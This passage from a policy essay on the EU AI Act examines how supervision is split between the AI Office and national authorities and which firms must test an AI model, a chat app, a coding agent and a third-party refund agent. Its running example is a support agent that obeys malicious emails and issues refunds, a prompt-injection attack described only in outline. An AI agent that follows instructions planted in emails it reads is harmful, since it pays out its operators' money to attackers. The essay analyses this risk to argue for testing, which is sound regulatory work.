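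The AI Office therefore supervises the chat app and the coding agent, while a national authority supervises the support agent. If the company bought the outside firm, the AI Office would supervise the support agent too, even if the agent's software stayed the same.

National authorities keep responsibility for several kinds of system, even where one company made both the model and the system:

- systems related to products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices;
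- systems in the Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. It would supervise the outside firm's support agent if the agent were part of an online marketplace that the EU had designated as very large.

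National authorities usually still supervise businesses that only use a system. If a hospital runs the coding agent on its own servers, the AI Office supervises the company that supplies the agent, but a national authority supervises how the hospital uses it. An investigation of one accident could easily involve both authorities.

For products under its control, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, demand access to the system and order the company to keep data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to enforce its decisions. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could owe up to about €1.4 million a day. A national authority that suspects a problem with the chat app can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office must reply within four months with its plans or its reasons for not acting.

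National supervision may start out weaker. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of the contact point due in August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A missing contact point is a poor sign, though it doesn't prove that a country has no competent inspectors.

These rules determine who enforces the duties on a product. They don't add a general duty to test it.

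### What the outside firm learns about the model

Under Article 53(1)(b), the company must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, though it may protect its trade secrets. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII of the Act, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, technical instructions for integration and information about training data, but not the results of safety tests.

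The firm might therefore learn how to connect its refund function without learning that a generic support agent obeyed 1.2% of malicious emails. It could make a good argument that it needs this result to understand the model's limitations, but the company could reply that the result describes one set-up rather than the model.

If the firm thinks the company is withholding required information, it can complain to the AI Office through a channel for downstream providers. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* says complainants must identify themselves. A firm whose product depends on the company's API may hesitate to do that. The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool that accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider.

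The firm would have stronger rights if it rebuilt its agent to sort job applications, because the system would then be high-risk. Under amended Article 25(4), the firm and the company would have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the list of supplied components, so the article now clearly applies to the company. Breaches of this duty can now lead to fines.

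A customer who turns one of the company's own products into a high-risk system, for example by using the chat app to rank job applicants, becomes the provider of that system. Under amended Article 25(2), the company must then give the customer documentation, describe known failures and provide access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the company has clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system, which it could do with one sentence in its terms.

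Both rules start to apply with the other high-risk duties, on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products. From those dates, providers must test high-risk systems before release.

Under amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A job-sorting agent that the firm launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years without such a change. The company might meanwhile replace the model behind its API, which could greatly change how the agent ranks people. It is debatable whether that would count as a change to the agent's design.

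### Who must test the products in the example

The table assumes that the support agent is not high-risk and is not part of a very large platform.

| Product | Who must test it | Who holds the evidence | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | The company, for systemic risks | The company has the test results and API traffic | AI Office |
| Chat app | The company, for systemic risks that arise when the model runs in the app | The company has the prompts, filters, tests and conversations | AI Office, for both model and app |
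| Coding agent | The company, for systemic risks that arise from its tools and long working time | The company has the tests and usage data, and customers have their own server logs | AI Office for the model and agent, national authorities for most business users |
| Support agent | Nobody has a general duty to test the finished product, though the company may need to test a generic version for systemic risks | The firm has the instructions, refund rules and customer records, and the company has the text that passes through its API | AI Office for the model, a national authority for the agent |

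The clearest gap concerns the support agent. The firm must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system, and it must not sell a prohibited one, but neither duty requires it to measure how often the agent follows instructions in a malicious email.

The national authority would also have trouble investigating a failure. Article 75(3) lets it get information about the underlying model through the AI Office if it cannot get that information itself, but only when it is investigating a high-risk system. If the support agent failed because of a weakness in the model, the authority might have to rely on whatever the firm and the company chose to share.

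A smaller gap remains even when the same company makes both the model and the app. Suppose the chat app often gives voters the wrong registration deadline. The company has all the evidence, and the AI Office supervises both the model and the app. But the company has no general duty under the Act to test for such errors before release unless they amount to a systemic risk. Better cooperation between companies wouldn't close this gap, because only one company is involved.

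### Is the gap serious?

The case for leaving low-risk products alone rests partly on the burden of complying with the Act. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU acknowledge that late standards and unfinished national arrangements made this burden heavier than expected. They also note that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and they narrow the definition of "safety component" so that systems aren't classified as high-risk without good reason.

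This argument is strong for ordinary refund errors. If the firm receives 50 malicious emails a year, its agent obeys 1.2% of them, and each success costs €200, the expected loss is €120 a year. Even a test costing €2,000 would be poor value, and the firm already has a reason to prevent the loss because it would lose its own money. Contract, consumer and data protection law also still apply to the agent.

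The calculation changes when many products share the same weakness. Suppose someone sends the same malicious email to 10,000 support agents, each of which can refund €5,000. If the agents respond independently and 1.2% obey, about 120 of them will pay out, for a total loss of €600,000. If they all run on the same weights and respond identically, there might be a 1.2% chance that every agent pays, which would cost €50 million. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the second involves a small chance of a very large loss that no individual firm would have found worth testing for.

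A shared weakness is mainly a reason for the company to test better. The company would need some facts from its customers, such as whether their agents have refund limits, so here it lacks information more than tests.

The case for a duty on the outside firm is stronger when other people bear the harm. If the support agent gives worse refunds to customers with foreign-sounding names, the firm may save money and the customers may never notice. Such bias is now easier to look for because the amended rules on sensitive data, in Article 4a, allow firms with ordinary AI systems to process data on characteristics such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect certain biases, subject to safeguards. But the article explicitly creates no obligation to look. Equality law may give a customer a remedy, but only if somebody discovers the pattern.

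The Act already has a narrower way to deal with such problems than classifying every support agent as high-risk, which would be expensive. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban applies regardless of a product's risk class. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they follow the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent" the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, which would be hard for a firm to show without testing its product.

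Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents that move money, change records or decide how to treat customers. It might require a firm to run a short set of tests on the finished agent, using cases that the model's provider supplies, and to repeat them when the agent or the model changes. A shop whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours would not have to run the tests. The firm with the refund agent would spend perhaps a day on them and would learn whether its own instructions and refund limit work, which the provider's tests cannot establish.
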